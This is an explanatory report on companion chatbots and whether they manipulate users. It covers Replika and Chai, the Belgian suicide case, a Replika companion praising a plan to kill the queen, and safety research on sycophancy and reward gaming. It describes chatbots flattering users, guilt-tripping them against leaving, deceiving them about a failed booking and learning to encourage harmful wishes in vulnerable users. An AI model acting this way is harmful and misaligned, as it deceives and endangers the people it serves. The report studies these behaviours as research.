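# Companion chatbot harms and lawsuits as evidence of manipulation by AI

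## Companion chatbots, manipulation and the two research traditions

A companion chatbot is a conversational program that a company designs, or that a person uses, for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support. Well-known examples are Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and Talkie. Since 2023, researchers have reported that some users come to depend on these chatbots and that some chatbots press users not to leave, and families have alleged in lawsuits that chatbots contributed to deaths. Two groups of researchers, one concerned with AI ethics and the other with AI safety, now cite these cases as evidence that AI can manipulate people, but they disagree about who or what does the manipulating.

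All modern chatbots imitate human conversation. A companion chatbot also plays a friend, mentor, relative or lover, and the user can often choose its background, voice and appearance, as Chen and Hiniker explain in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026). A general assistant such as ChatGPT is marketed as a tool for questions and tasks. But people sometimes form a relationship with an assistant they had opened for work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This report therefore covers ChatGPT as well as companion apps.

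*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, which found that about half used chatbots. Ten per cent of US adults used them for emotional support or advice, and 4%, or roughly ten million people, used them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five said they got emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

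Figures for teenagers are higher but less reliable. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues cite in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), 72% had tried an AI companion at least once. Yet only 64% of American teenagers use chatbots of any kind, according to the Pew figure in Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). The surveys had different samples and wording, and the companion survey probably counted a good deal of ordinary chatbot use as companion use. Its finding that 33% used companions for things like friendship, role-play, emotional support or romance may be more informative. The supply of companion apps has clearly grown, from 16 active apps in 2022 to 337 by July 2025, according to a count cited by Rauh and colleagues.

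The apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so revenue depends on how much people use them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study of how such apps respond to farewells, treats that link as a possible motive for keeping users in the chat. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion app Talkie, lists the same sources of income in a draft filing for its Hong Kong stock listing. Its AI products, which also include a video generator, averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025 and had about 1.77 million paying users. Most users therefore bring in money only if they come back and either see advertisements or start paying. Three of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined give users in-app currency for their first visit each day.

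Flat subscriptions make a company's incentive to prolong conversations somewhat less clear. Running the models accounts for more than 90% of MiniMax's cost of sales, so a subscriber who talks for longer costs the company more, though she may also be more likely to renew.

### ELIZA and the readiness to bond

People grew attached to conversational programs long before anyone sold them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the first chatbot in *ELIZA* (1966). The program scanned each sentence for a keyword, matched the surrounding words to a template and put them into a stock reply. It could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" by keeping everything after "I am", whatever those words were. When it found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or went back to something earlier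 in the conversation.

Weizenbaum had the program play a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose. The user read understanding into the program's replies in the same way, and so kept a "sense of being heard and understood".

The strength of the reaction alarmed him. He later recalled that his secretary, when she first tried ELIZA, asked him to leave the room so that she could continue in private (Smithsonian magazine, *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*). One anecdote is weak evidence, but he had already noted in 1966 that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In 1976 he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking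 in quite normal people", and argued that some tasks should never be given to computers. John McCarthy, a founder of the field of AI, replied that computer psychotherapy would be moral if it cured people.

Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect, in which users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its mechanisms justify. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish this tendency from human-like design, which includes the names, voices and emotional language that developers add on purpose. Companion apps have far more of these features than ELIZA had, and their fluency may make the effect stronger. But users responded to ELIZA this way even though it wasn't optimized for any metric and nobody earned money from longer conversations, so attachment to a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot manipulated anyone.

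### How developers train a chatbot

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and adjusts the numbers so that the model assigns a slightly higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The text includes novels with jealous lovers and sulking friends. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) write that imitating such material is the simplest way for a language model to end up producing manipulative language.

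A model that only predicts text is erratic in conversation, so developers next collect human judgments. Typically, raters read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to estimate how much a rater would like any given answer. This estimate is called the reward, and further training teaches the chatbot to produce answers that score higher.

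That further training is reinforcement learning. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Developers can also base rewards on ordinary users' thumbs-up clicks, ratings or time spent, as the companion app Chai did with engagement signals.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, and training on human ratings can produce it. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and one answer praises it while another points out that it will lose money. If 55 raters in 100 prefer the praise, the reward model will tend to score praise slightly higher. Reinforcement learning favours higher-scoring answers, so it can turn that slight preference into a habit, even if nobody at the company wanted flattery. The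 *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training too hard for human approval can make models sycophantic or deceptive. Ratings from users may carry a greater risk than ratings from paid staff, since the user is grading an answer about her own plan.

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. Sycophancy is a failure of alignment because the developer wanted a helpful product but trained it for approval, which only partly overlaps with helpfulness. Developers' and users' intentions can also conflict. The developer of a companion app may intend longer sessions while the user intends to go to sleep. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the international report as calling a system misaligned if its goals conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". By that definition,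 a chatbot could do exactly what its developer wanted and still be misaligned.

### Four questions about one goodbye

In ordinary use, manipulation is influence that serves the influencer by bypassing a person's judgment, for example through guilt, pressure or concealment. This definition leaves open how to recognise manipulation by a machine. Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions and found that they rely on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An invented case can illustrate these four criteria. At midnight a woman tells her companion app that she is going to bed, and the app replies, "Already? I'll just sit here in the dark until you're back. I had something to tell you about us."

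A system has an incentive to behave in some way if the behaviour raises its reward in training. One can look for such an incentive by tracing how a message could raise the reward through its effect on the user. For example, a message could make her feel guilty, the guilt could keep her in the chat, and the longer chat could earn a higher reward. This path exists if the developer trained on session length, but may not if the reward came only from paid raters who judged single replies. A reward that covers weeks of use opens more paths, because it can also reflect the effects of a habit, which no single reply creates. The company's incentive is separate from the system's, since the company may profit from long sessions even if session length played no part in training.

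Covertness is the degree to which the woman is unaware of how the system is trying to change what she does. She can see the guilt in the message, but she probably cannot see whether training favoured such messages because they keep people talking. Carroll and colleagues think some covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, since they class influence that a person notices as persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she does not. They leave open exactly what has to stay hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy that sometimes misleads. It seems to mislead in the case of guilt, because a guilt trip can work on someone who recognises it.

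Carroll and colleagues discuss a counterfactual test for harm, under which the message harmed her if she would have been better off without it. Perhaps she lost half an hour of sleep but enjoyed the conversation. The lost sleep is trivial for one night but may not be over a year. The answer also depends on whether she would otherwise have slept or used another app, and choosing that comparison already involves a judgment about what is good for her.

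Intent is the hardest condition to establish, because somebody has to show planning inside a machine. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The condition is meant to exclude accidents. Without it, a chatbot that produced the goodbye message once, while trying out replies at random during training, could count as a manipulator.

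The words alone are not enough to settle the question, because they could have come about in different ways. A company employee may have instructed the model to discourage goodbyes, in which case a person had the intent. The model may have reproduced a line typical of romance fiction, in which case perhaps nobody did. Or reinforcement learning may have favoured the line because it kept users talking. In that case, the line's effect on users explains why the chatbot produces it, but the chatbot may not compute anything about that effect when it does so.

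Researchers could say goodbye to the app ten thousand times and count the guilt trips. A high count would rule out chance, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* explains intent roughly as a systematic pattern of this kind. But a model imitating novels could also produce a high count. A stricter test follows from a definition of agency that Carroll and colleagues discuss, in which an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects on the world. Researchers could set up conditions in which guilt makes users leave sooner, then see whether the guilt trips stop. If they stop only after the model is retrained on the new outcomes, the reward was driving them. Stopping within a conversation, without retraining, would be closer to planning. Other definitions require knowing what the system predicts and values, which researchers cannot read directly from a language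 model. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure intent.

Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a human manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about the means. That standard seems easier to apply to a company than to a model. Carroll and colleagues also insist that discussing a system's intent does not absolve the people who designed it.

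### The ethics and safety traditions

Researchers in the AI ethics tradition study the harms that AI products and their makers do to people now, with attention to power, design and accountability. They count lost money, lost privacy and emotional dependence as harms in their own right. For example, Rauh and colleagues, most of them at Trinity College Dublin, took five companion apps through a script from sign-up to cancelling a subscription. They recorded dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the company by steering users into acts they did not intend. They found 87 in how the apps presented information and 100 in how the apps laid out choices, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X". Their definition applies "regardless of designer intent", so they don't have to answer the hardest of the four questions. They hold the company responsible for what its product does and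 address their recommendations to regulators.

The AI safety tradition studies AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, including far more capable future systems. Its researchers count the injury to the user as a harm, and they also worry that it shows training can produce behaviour nobody chose. They look for the cause in the training data and the reward. A central concern is feedback gaming, in which a system raises its feedback score in ways that do not serve the user, including deception and manipulation. The most extreme concern is loss of control, in which AI systems operate beyond anyone's control. Experts differ widely on how likely that is, according to ASIS International's summary of the international report. Developers remain responsible for faults traced to the reward, because they chose the reward and have the job of fixing it.

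The two traditions overlap. Carroll and colleagues aimed to study manipulation that system designers did not intend, which is a safety question. But they published at a conference on equity and access in algorithms, and they recommended audits and more democratic control of AI systems alongside technical work.

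## Replika and Chai: attachment and engagement training before 2024

Replika grew out of a chatbot made in memory of Roman Mazurenko, who died in a traffic accident in Moscow in 2015. His friend Eugenia Kuyda was an entrepreneur, and her company, Luka, built the chatbot from thousands of his text messages. Kuyda later said that people who tried it mostly wanted to talk about themselves. Luka made an app for that purpose and launched it as Replika in 2017. Each user named a companion, which adapted to them as they talked.

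Luka advertised "an AI companion who cares", according to Ta, Griffith and colleagues (2020), whose *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* was an early study of Replika's users. The company also presented the app as a support for people who were depressed, suicidal or isolated, and by 2022 it had more than 10 million users, as *Replika in the Metaverse* reports. (Advocacy groups complained about Replika's marketing to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2025.)

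Basic conversation with Replika was free. A subscription, which cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, let users make the companion a partner or spouse, among other roles. About half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). By early 2023, Replika was earning around $2 million a month from paid features, the Inquirer reported in *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*.

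Many early users described Replika as good company. Ta and colleagues downloaded 4,434 reviews from Google's app store and kept the 1,854 that mentioned social support. Of these, 77% described companionship and 45% emotional support, such as feeling loved or being able to talk without fear of judgment. These percentages don't measure how many users felt supported, because the researchers excluded reviews that did not mention support. Their separate survey of 66 users is more informative on that point. In it, 43 described companionship, while 23 saw no effect on their lives or were unsure of one. *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions* found that 14 of 59 users had come to Replika because they were lonely.

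### The four markers of attachment

Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adults. It holds that people under stress seek out a figure they expect to protect or comfort them. Such a bond has four markers: people stay close to the figure, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort (a "safe haven") and draw enough security from it to act confidently elsewhere (a "secure base"). Harvard Business School researcher Julian De Freitas argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) that users of companion chatbots show all four.

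There is fairly direct evidence that some users felt close to Replika. In interviews that De Freitas cites, 14 users described talking to the app every day, and some kept it open while they worked. De Freitas and colleagues tried to measure the bond by surveying 101 users from Replika forums on Reddit. Participants chose which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best matched their relationship with Replika, then did the same for friends, relatives, colleagues, apps and brands. Only a close family member scored higher than Replika. Participants also said they could count on Replika more than on a close friend. But forum members are probably among the keenest users, and these participants may have been unusually solitary, since they felt about as close to their colleagues as to apps and brands.

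To measure distress at separation, the same team asked 120 users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. Expected mourning was 64 out of 100 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Expected disappointment was about 75 for both Replika and a favourite app. This contrast matters because people might say "mourn" when they only mean that they would miss a useful product. However, Replika's chief executive helped the researchers recruit through the company's channels, and people often predict their feelings badly.

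Users seem to find comfort in companions. De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube. In a survey of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped keep them from suicide. But in a study of daily texting, a companion reduced loneliness less than a randomly assigned human peer did, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

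The claim that companions serve as a secure base has the weakest support, as De Freitas acknowledges. In one study, students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university than students without the app. This is consistent with a secure base, but the study did not compare the companion with other kinds of support. Other researchers suspect that companions displace human contact, and later trials of emotional dependence examined this question.

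The review *Human-AI attachment* reports that some scholars want a stricter definition of attachment, under which the same person must seek out the AI when upset, suffer when separated from it and consistently find safety or comfort in it. Much of the Replika evidence comes from different groups of users, each assessed on one or two of these markers. This evidence makes it plausible that some users are attached, but it doesn't show how many meet the full definition.

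Users may also feel that the companion needs them, and a company or a trained model can exploit that feeling. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who worried about what would become of the companion if the user could no longer talk to it. Other users wrote that they felt guilty about deleting an account or leaving it idle. De Freitas argues that a companion that acts distressed draws on people's urge to give care as well as their wish to receive it, so leaving goes against both. Researchers later found appeals to guilt when they audited goodbyes on apps including Replika and Chai, as the Harvard Gazette reported in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

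### Italy's order and the end of erotic role-play

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to immediately stop processing Italian users' data, after press reports of risks to children and vulnerable adults, according to a legal note on JD Supra. *Italian DPA Clamps Down on 'Replika', An AI Conversational Agent* explains that Replika did not verify ages at sign-up or block users who explicitly said they were minors. The authority also argued that the app's ability to intervene in a person's mood, which Luka advertised as a benefit, could increase the risks to people who are still developing or emotionally fragile.

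In *AI* (2025), the Italian Data Protection Authority announced that it had fined Luka €5 million and opened a new investigation into how the company trained its model. An appeal was pending at the time. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a summary under the same title. The Italian authority found that, until the day of the 2023 order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing the data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. These findings concern privacy law and do not establish whether the chatbot manipulated anyone.

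In 2023, Luka had 20 days to satisfy the Italian authority or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and also removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, worldwide. Companions that had flirted and "sexted" with users now replied, "let's change the subject". Adult users had no warning and did not know whether the feature would return. Some described heartbreak and sexual rejection on Reddit, where the forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

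Luka had changed everyone's companion at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to any one user's state of mind. This gave researchers a natural experiment, an event outside their control that they could study much as they would a treatment. De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts written in January and February 2023 on Replika forums on Reddit. They used one language model to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral, and another to classify it by its main emotion.

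Before the update, the forums had about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day, and afterwards they had 141 negative and 60 positive. The total number of posts also quadrupled, so a better measure is the share of negative posts, which rose from about 25% to 38%. The researchers found no similar rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain it.

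To check that the software had picked up grief, two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled sad. Sixty-five did express sadness, and 40 tied it to the complete loss of the companion. Posts with phrases that suggested mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Many users were also angry customers, and posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321 over the same period.

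The people who posted on Reddit after the update were not all the same people who had posted before it, and upset users had more reason to post. No classifier can correct for this, so the figures measure the forum's mood, but not how many users became unwell.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Some imagined an update that made their companion cold and uninterested in them, while others imagined one that changed nothing. Average mourning was 51 out of 100 for the cold companion and 8 for the unchanged one. If the company also offered to restore the old version, mourning for the cold companion fell to 39. In another experiment, the update made the companion so capable that it was in love with over 600 other users at once. Mourning was 40 for that update, compared with 21 for one that only improved the companion's language skills. Because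 participants were randomly assigned, the results support a causal claim, but only about reactions to an imagined loss.

Later work supports the finding. The published version of the study covers 54,861 posts and adds OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, according to Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*. In this version, the negative share on the Replika forum rose from 13% before the update to 38% after it. The earlier version gave a higher starting share but the same share after the update. Reactions to the ChatGPT change were similar but milder. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) extended the method to 19 disruptions on several platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the disruptions, according to the summary in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026).

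When Luka removed the feature, nobody used the companions' affection to steer users, so the episode is poor evidence of manipulation and much better evidence of dependence on a company. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* quotes one account of Replika users' feelings that describes the user and the companion as two lovers whom the company keeps apart. Users who saw it that way blamed Luka and kept trusting the chatbot.

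### How Chai selected replies for engagement

Chai is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, March 2023) describes how Chai's developers made these chatbots more engaging. The developers state that they consider engagement and entertainment the critical property of a social chatbot. They began with GPT-J, a freely available language model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on novels and other literature because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.

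Next they needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to label them would have been slow and expensive, so the developers took labels from what users did. They had 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, and they tried three signals:

- **Continuation.** A reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send a set number of further messages. If the number was two, the last two replies in a conversation counted as failures and all the earlier ones as successes.
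- **Retries.** Users could press a button to have the chatbot produce a different reply. A reply that the user sent back in this way counted as a failure.
- **Stars.** The app asked users to rate about 5% of replies from one to four stars, and a reply counted as a success if it reached a chosen number.

The developers trained a reward model on these labels to estimate the probability that a reply would count as a success, given the recent conversation. For each user message, the chatbot generated four candidate replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N selection (N is the number of candidates), differs from reinforcement learning because it does not change the chatbot itself. Irvine and colleagues described it as a first step towards reinforcement learning with the same reward.

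One group of live users talked to the chatbot with the reward model, and another talked to the same chatbot without it. In short tests, a reward model trained on 12 million examples of continuation made conversations 51% longer on average. Each tenfold increase in examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain. The largest gain given in the abstract is 70%.

A longer test followed new users for 30 days and compared three versions of the reward with no reward model at all.

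| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative to the group without a reward model. If 10 users in 100 would have been active on the thirtieth day anyway, a 30% gain would make it 13. The paper does not give the starting figure, and it is plainly an unfinished draft, with an "X" in place of several numbers. But new users were randomly assigned to groups of at least 10,000 each, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

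The reward that produced the longest conversations increased user retention the least. Screening out replies that users disliked barely lengthened conversations but doubled the gain in retention. A good part of Chai's gain may therefore have come from better replies. But users can also return because they have become dependent on the chatbot, and the tests could not distinguish between these causes because the developers did not measure loneliness, sleep or anything else about users' lives.

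By Carroll and colleagues' criteria, Chai's system had an incentive to manipulate, since a reply that made a user feel too guilty to leave would have counted as a success. The incentive was short-term, because the reward depended only on the next message or two. Irvine and colleagues did not report which kinds of reply the reward model favoured, so their paper does not show that it favoured guilt or flattery. The paper does establish that Chai chose engagement as its target, built a reward from it and increased engagement.

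### A death in Belgium and a sentencing in London

The same month the paper appeared, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man it called Pierre, a health researcher in his thirties with two young children. He had become extremely anxious about climate change and had spent about six weeks confiding in a character called Eliza on Chai. His widow found the conversations after his death and showed them to the newspaper. In them, the chatbot wrote that he loved it more than his wife and that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would save the planet, and, by the widow's account, the chatbot did not try to dissuade him. She said he would still be alive without those conversations.

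The messages are the best-supported part of this account. His widow believes they caused his death. She knew him well, but he was already in distress, and nobody can know what he would have done without the app. The account comes from press interviews and chat records, and no court has tested it. It is also not publicly known whether Chai's reward model selected any of the replies he received. A chatbot trained on novels could have produced a jealous declaration of love without a reward model.

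Chai's founders accepted some responsibility for the product. Thomas Rialan, who co-wrote the engagement paper, told *Vice* that it would be wrong to blame the underlying language model, because Chai had optimised the chatbot to be more emotional, fun and engaging. The company added a warning that appeared when users discussed suicide. When *Vice* tried the app afterwards, it still gave harmful replies about suicide.

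The other early case, which has a court record, involves Replika. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He admitted an offence under the Treason Act, and in October 2023 a judge at the Old Bailey in London sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure psychiatric hospital. He had joined Replika in early December 2021 and exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion called Sarai, which he regarded as his girlfriend. Prosecutors read some of the messages to the court. Sarai replied that it was impressed when he said he was an assassin, and called it "very wise" when he said his purpose was to assassinate the queen.

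It is therefore well established that the chatbot encouraged him, but not that it gave him the idea, and the order of events suggests it did not. Prosecutors said that he wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre at Amritsar, and that he had earlier applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards to get near the royal family. The judge found that he had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. Sarai's replies look like crude sycophancy and may have strengthened his resolve. The court did not have to decide how much they did so, or how Luka had trained a companion to answer that way.

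## How safety research modelled manipulation before the lawsuits

Years before families sued chatbot companies, AI safety researchers had worked out how a system could learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. A system whose reward depends on how people respond can increase that reward by serving them better, but also by changing them or exploiting their weaknesses. Researchers first studied this problem in recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or articles a person sees.

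### Recommenders that change their users

A news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making people more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the second method "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A recommender might change what its users like, for instance by showing a reader so many outrage-provoking stories that he comes to want them. It might also drive away people whose tastes are hard to predict, which changes who its users are.

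Such a shift can be harmless or even the system's purpose. A collision alarm makes drivers brake, so fewer of the crashes it predicts happen. The news recommender is different because its developer wanted good predictions about existing readers and never specified which ways of raising the score were acceptable.

One common defence is to train a system only on immediate results, so that it gets no credit for influence that benefits it later. Krueger and colleagues built a small game to test this. In each round, a program could cooperate or defect. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but gained it a full point in the next round. A program trained only on the current round's points should therefore defect every time, and the baseline programs did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst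 fifth with copies of the best. Many programs now cooperated, although the reward was the same, because copies that happened to cooperate scored better later and were therefore copied more often.

In a simulated news service, the same addition made the recommender more accurate and made readers' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems may not learn to improve their accuracy by changing readers' interests. The simulation cannot show how much real news feeds change people, because Krueger and colleagues built it so that seeing an article always increased interest in the topic. As a remedy, they tried moving each program between separate copies of its environment so that it could not profit from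 its own earlier influence. This worked in the small games but failed in the news service.

Krueger and colleagues warned that the same problem could arise wherever developers train models on human feedback, since changing people's preferences can make them easier to satisfy.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. It simulated users whose preferences can be pictured as directions on a compass, all starting near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences lay near certain other directions chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The long-term recommender drove users strongly towards one of these directions. A recommender trained on immediate engagement pushed them the same way, but less far.

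The long-term recommender did better on the usual measure, engagement, scoring 7.49 against the short-term recommender's 5.71. The researchers then calculated how much the same recommendations would have been worth to users given their original preferences. On that measure, the long-term recommender's choices were worth almost nothing (−0.08), while the short-term recommender's scored 1.99.

The researchers next changed the reward to give credit for recommendations that would have suited users' original preferences, and for those that would have suited the preferences users develop when they see random items. The random items stood in for how tastes change without a recommender's influence. Under the new reward, engagement fell to 5.28, but the score based on original preferences rose to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this method also penalises good changes, such as when a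 user discovers a new interest and is glad of it.

They also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which long-term training would exploit users, and that in 2022 nobody had measured how much real recommenders exploited them. Both papers therefore showed that the incentive could exist and that training could lead a recommender to act on it. The theory could then be applied to chatbots, which write each message for the person who will read it, whereas recommenders can only choose among existing items.

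### Sycophancy in human ratings

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, soon found signs of a similar incentive in the ratings that developers use to train assistants. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that all five were sycophantic. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

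To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these descriptions to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, though people also tended to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but reinforcement learning can amplify a small preference.

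Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 had a similar weakness. Researchers tested it on 266 common misconceptions, each with a bare correction and a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception. The endorsement scored higher 95% of the time. Corrections with a good explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

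Training on this reward had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to slant its feedback towards the user's tastes and to repeat users' errors. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers, as Chai did with its own reward model, two kinds of sycophancy declined. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues had therefore found an incentive to flatter, but not shown that it was the main cause of the flattery.

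Later work has partly filled this gap. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and offers a causal account in which biased comparisons produce a biased reward, and training then amplifies the bias. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, while every model with further training did so at least sometimes. This fits the suspicion that human ratings contribute to sycophancy but does not isolate their effect, because further training also includes imitating example answers. Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover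 all sycophancy.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, make the different criticism that researchers call answers sycophantic without measuring how people perceive them. This matters for companion chatbots, whose users may hear agreement as kindness. Most of the 2023 tests also concerned facts, poems and arguments. An assistant that gives in to a user about which country grows the most rice is wrong but rarely dangerous. Showing that the same pressure could make a chatbot encourage an addiction was a further step.

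### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, appeared in November 2024, within weeks of the first lawsuit over a death linked to Character.AI, but its argument grew out of research on recommender systems and sycophancy.

This paper introduced the term feedback gaming for winning good ratings in ways that do not serve the user. An older term, feedback tampering, suggests a deep and lasting change in what a person wants, like the change in the simulated recommender's users. A chatbot can game feedback without changing what a person wants. For example, it can tell a gambler that one more bet is fine when he already wants to hear that.

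The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model with eight billion parameters, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Language models also played the users, usually another copy of the same Llama model. A third model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Training then ran in rounds:

1. The chatbot talked with simulated users for one or two turns.
2. The simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10.
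3. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. The training program made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely, and the altered chatbot began the next round.

For the fourth step, the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad. Ordinary preference training needs comparisons between two answers to the same request, which users rarely supply. The researchers repeated the rounds until the ratings stopped rising, and did this in four settings.

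| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | Silence about an error in the booking system | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | The user tries it, enjoys it and rates the later replies more highly | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
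| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot rarely behaved badly outside some of the advice conversations, although it was already quite sycophantic about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets described a plan to pay for them by selling medication from her workplace. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her she was only borrowing against her future winnings.

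The chatbot's replies vary at random, and each round of KTO builds on whichever kind got better ratings in the last, without searching for a way to deceive people. Williams and colleagues got similar results with an earlier training method and with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the cause seems to be the feedback rather than a quirk of KTO or of one model.

### Two vulnerable users in a hundred

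Most people would not give a thumbs up to a therapist who praised theft, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with a mixture of users, only some of whom would reward encouragement. The chatbot saw notes that described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

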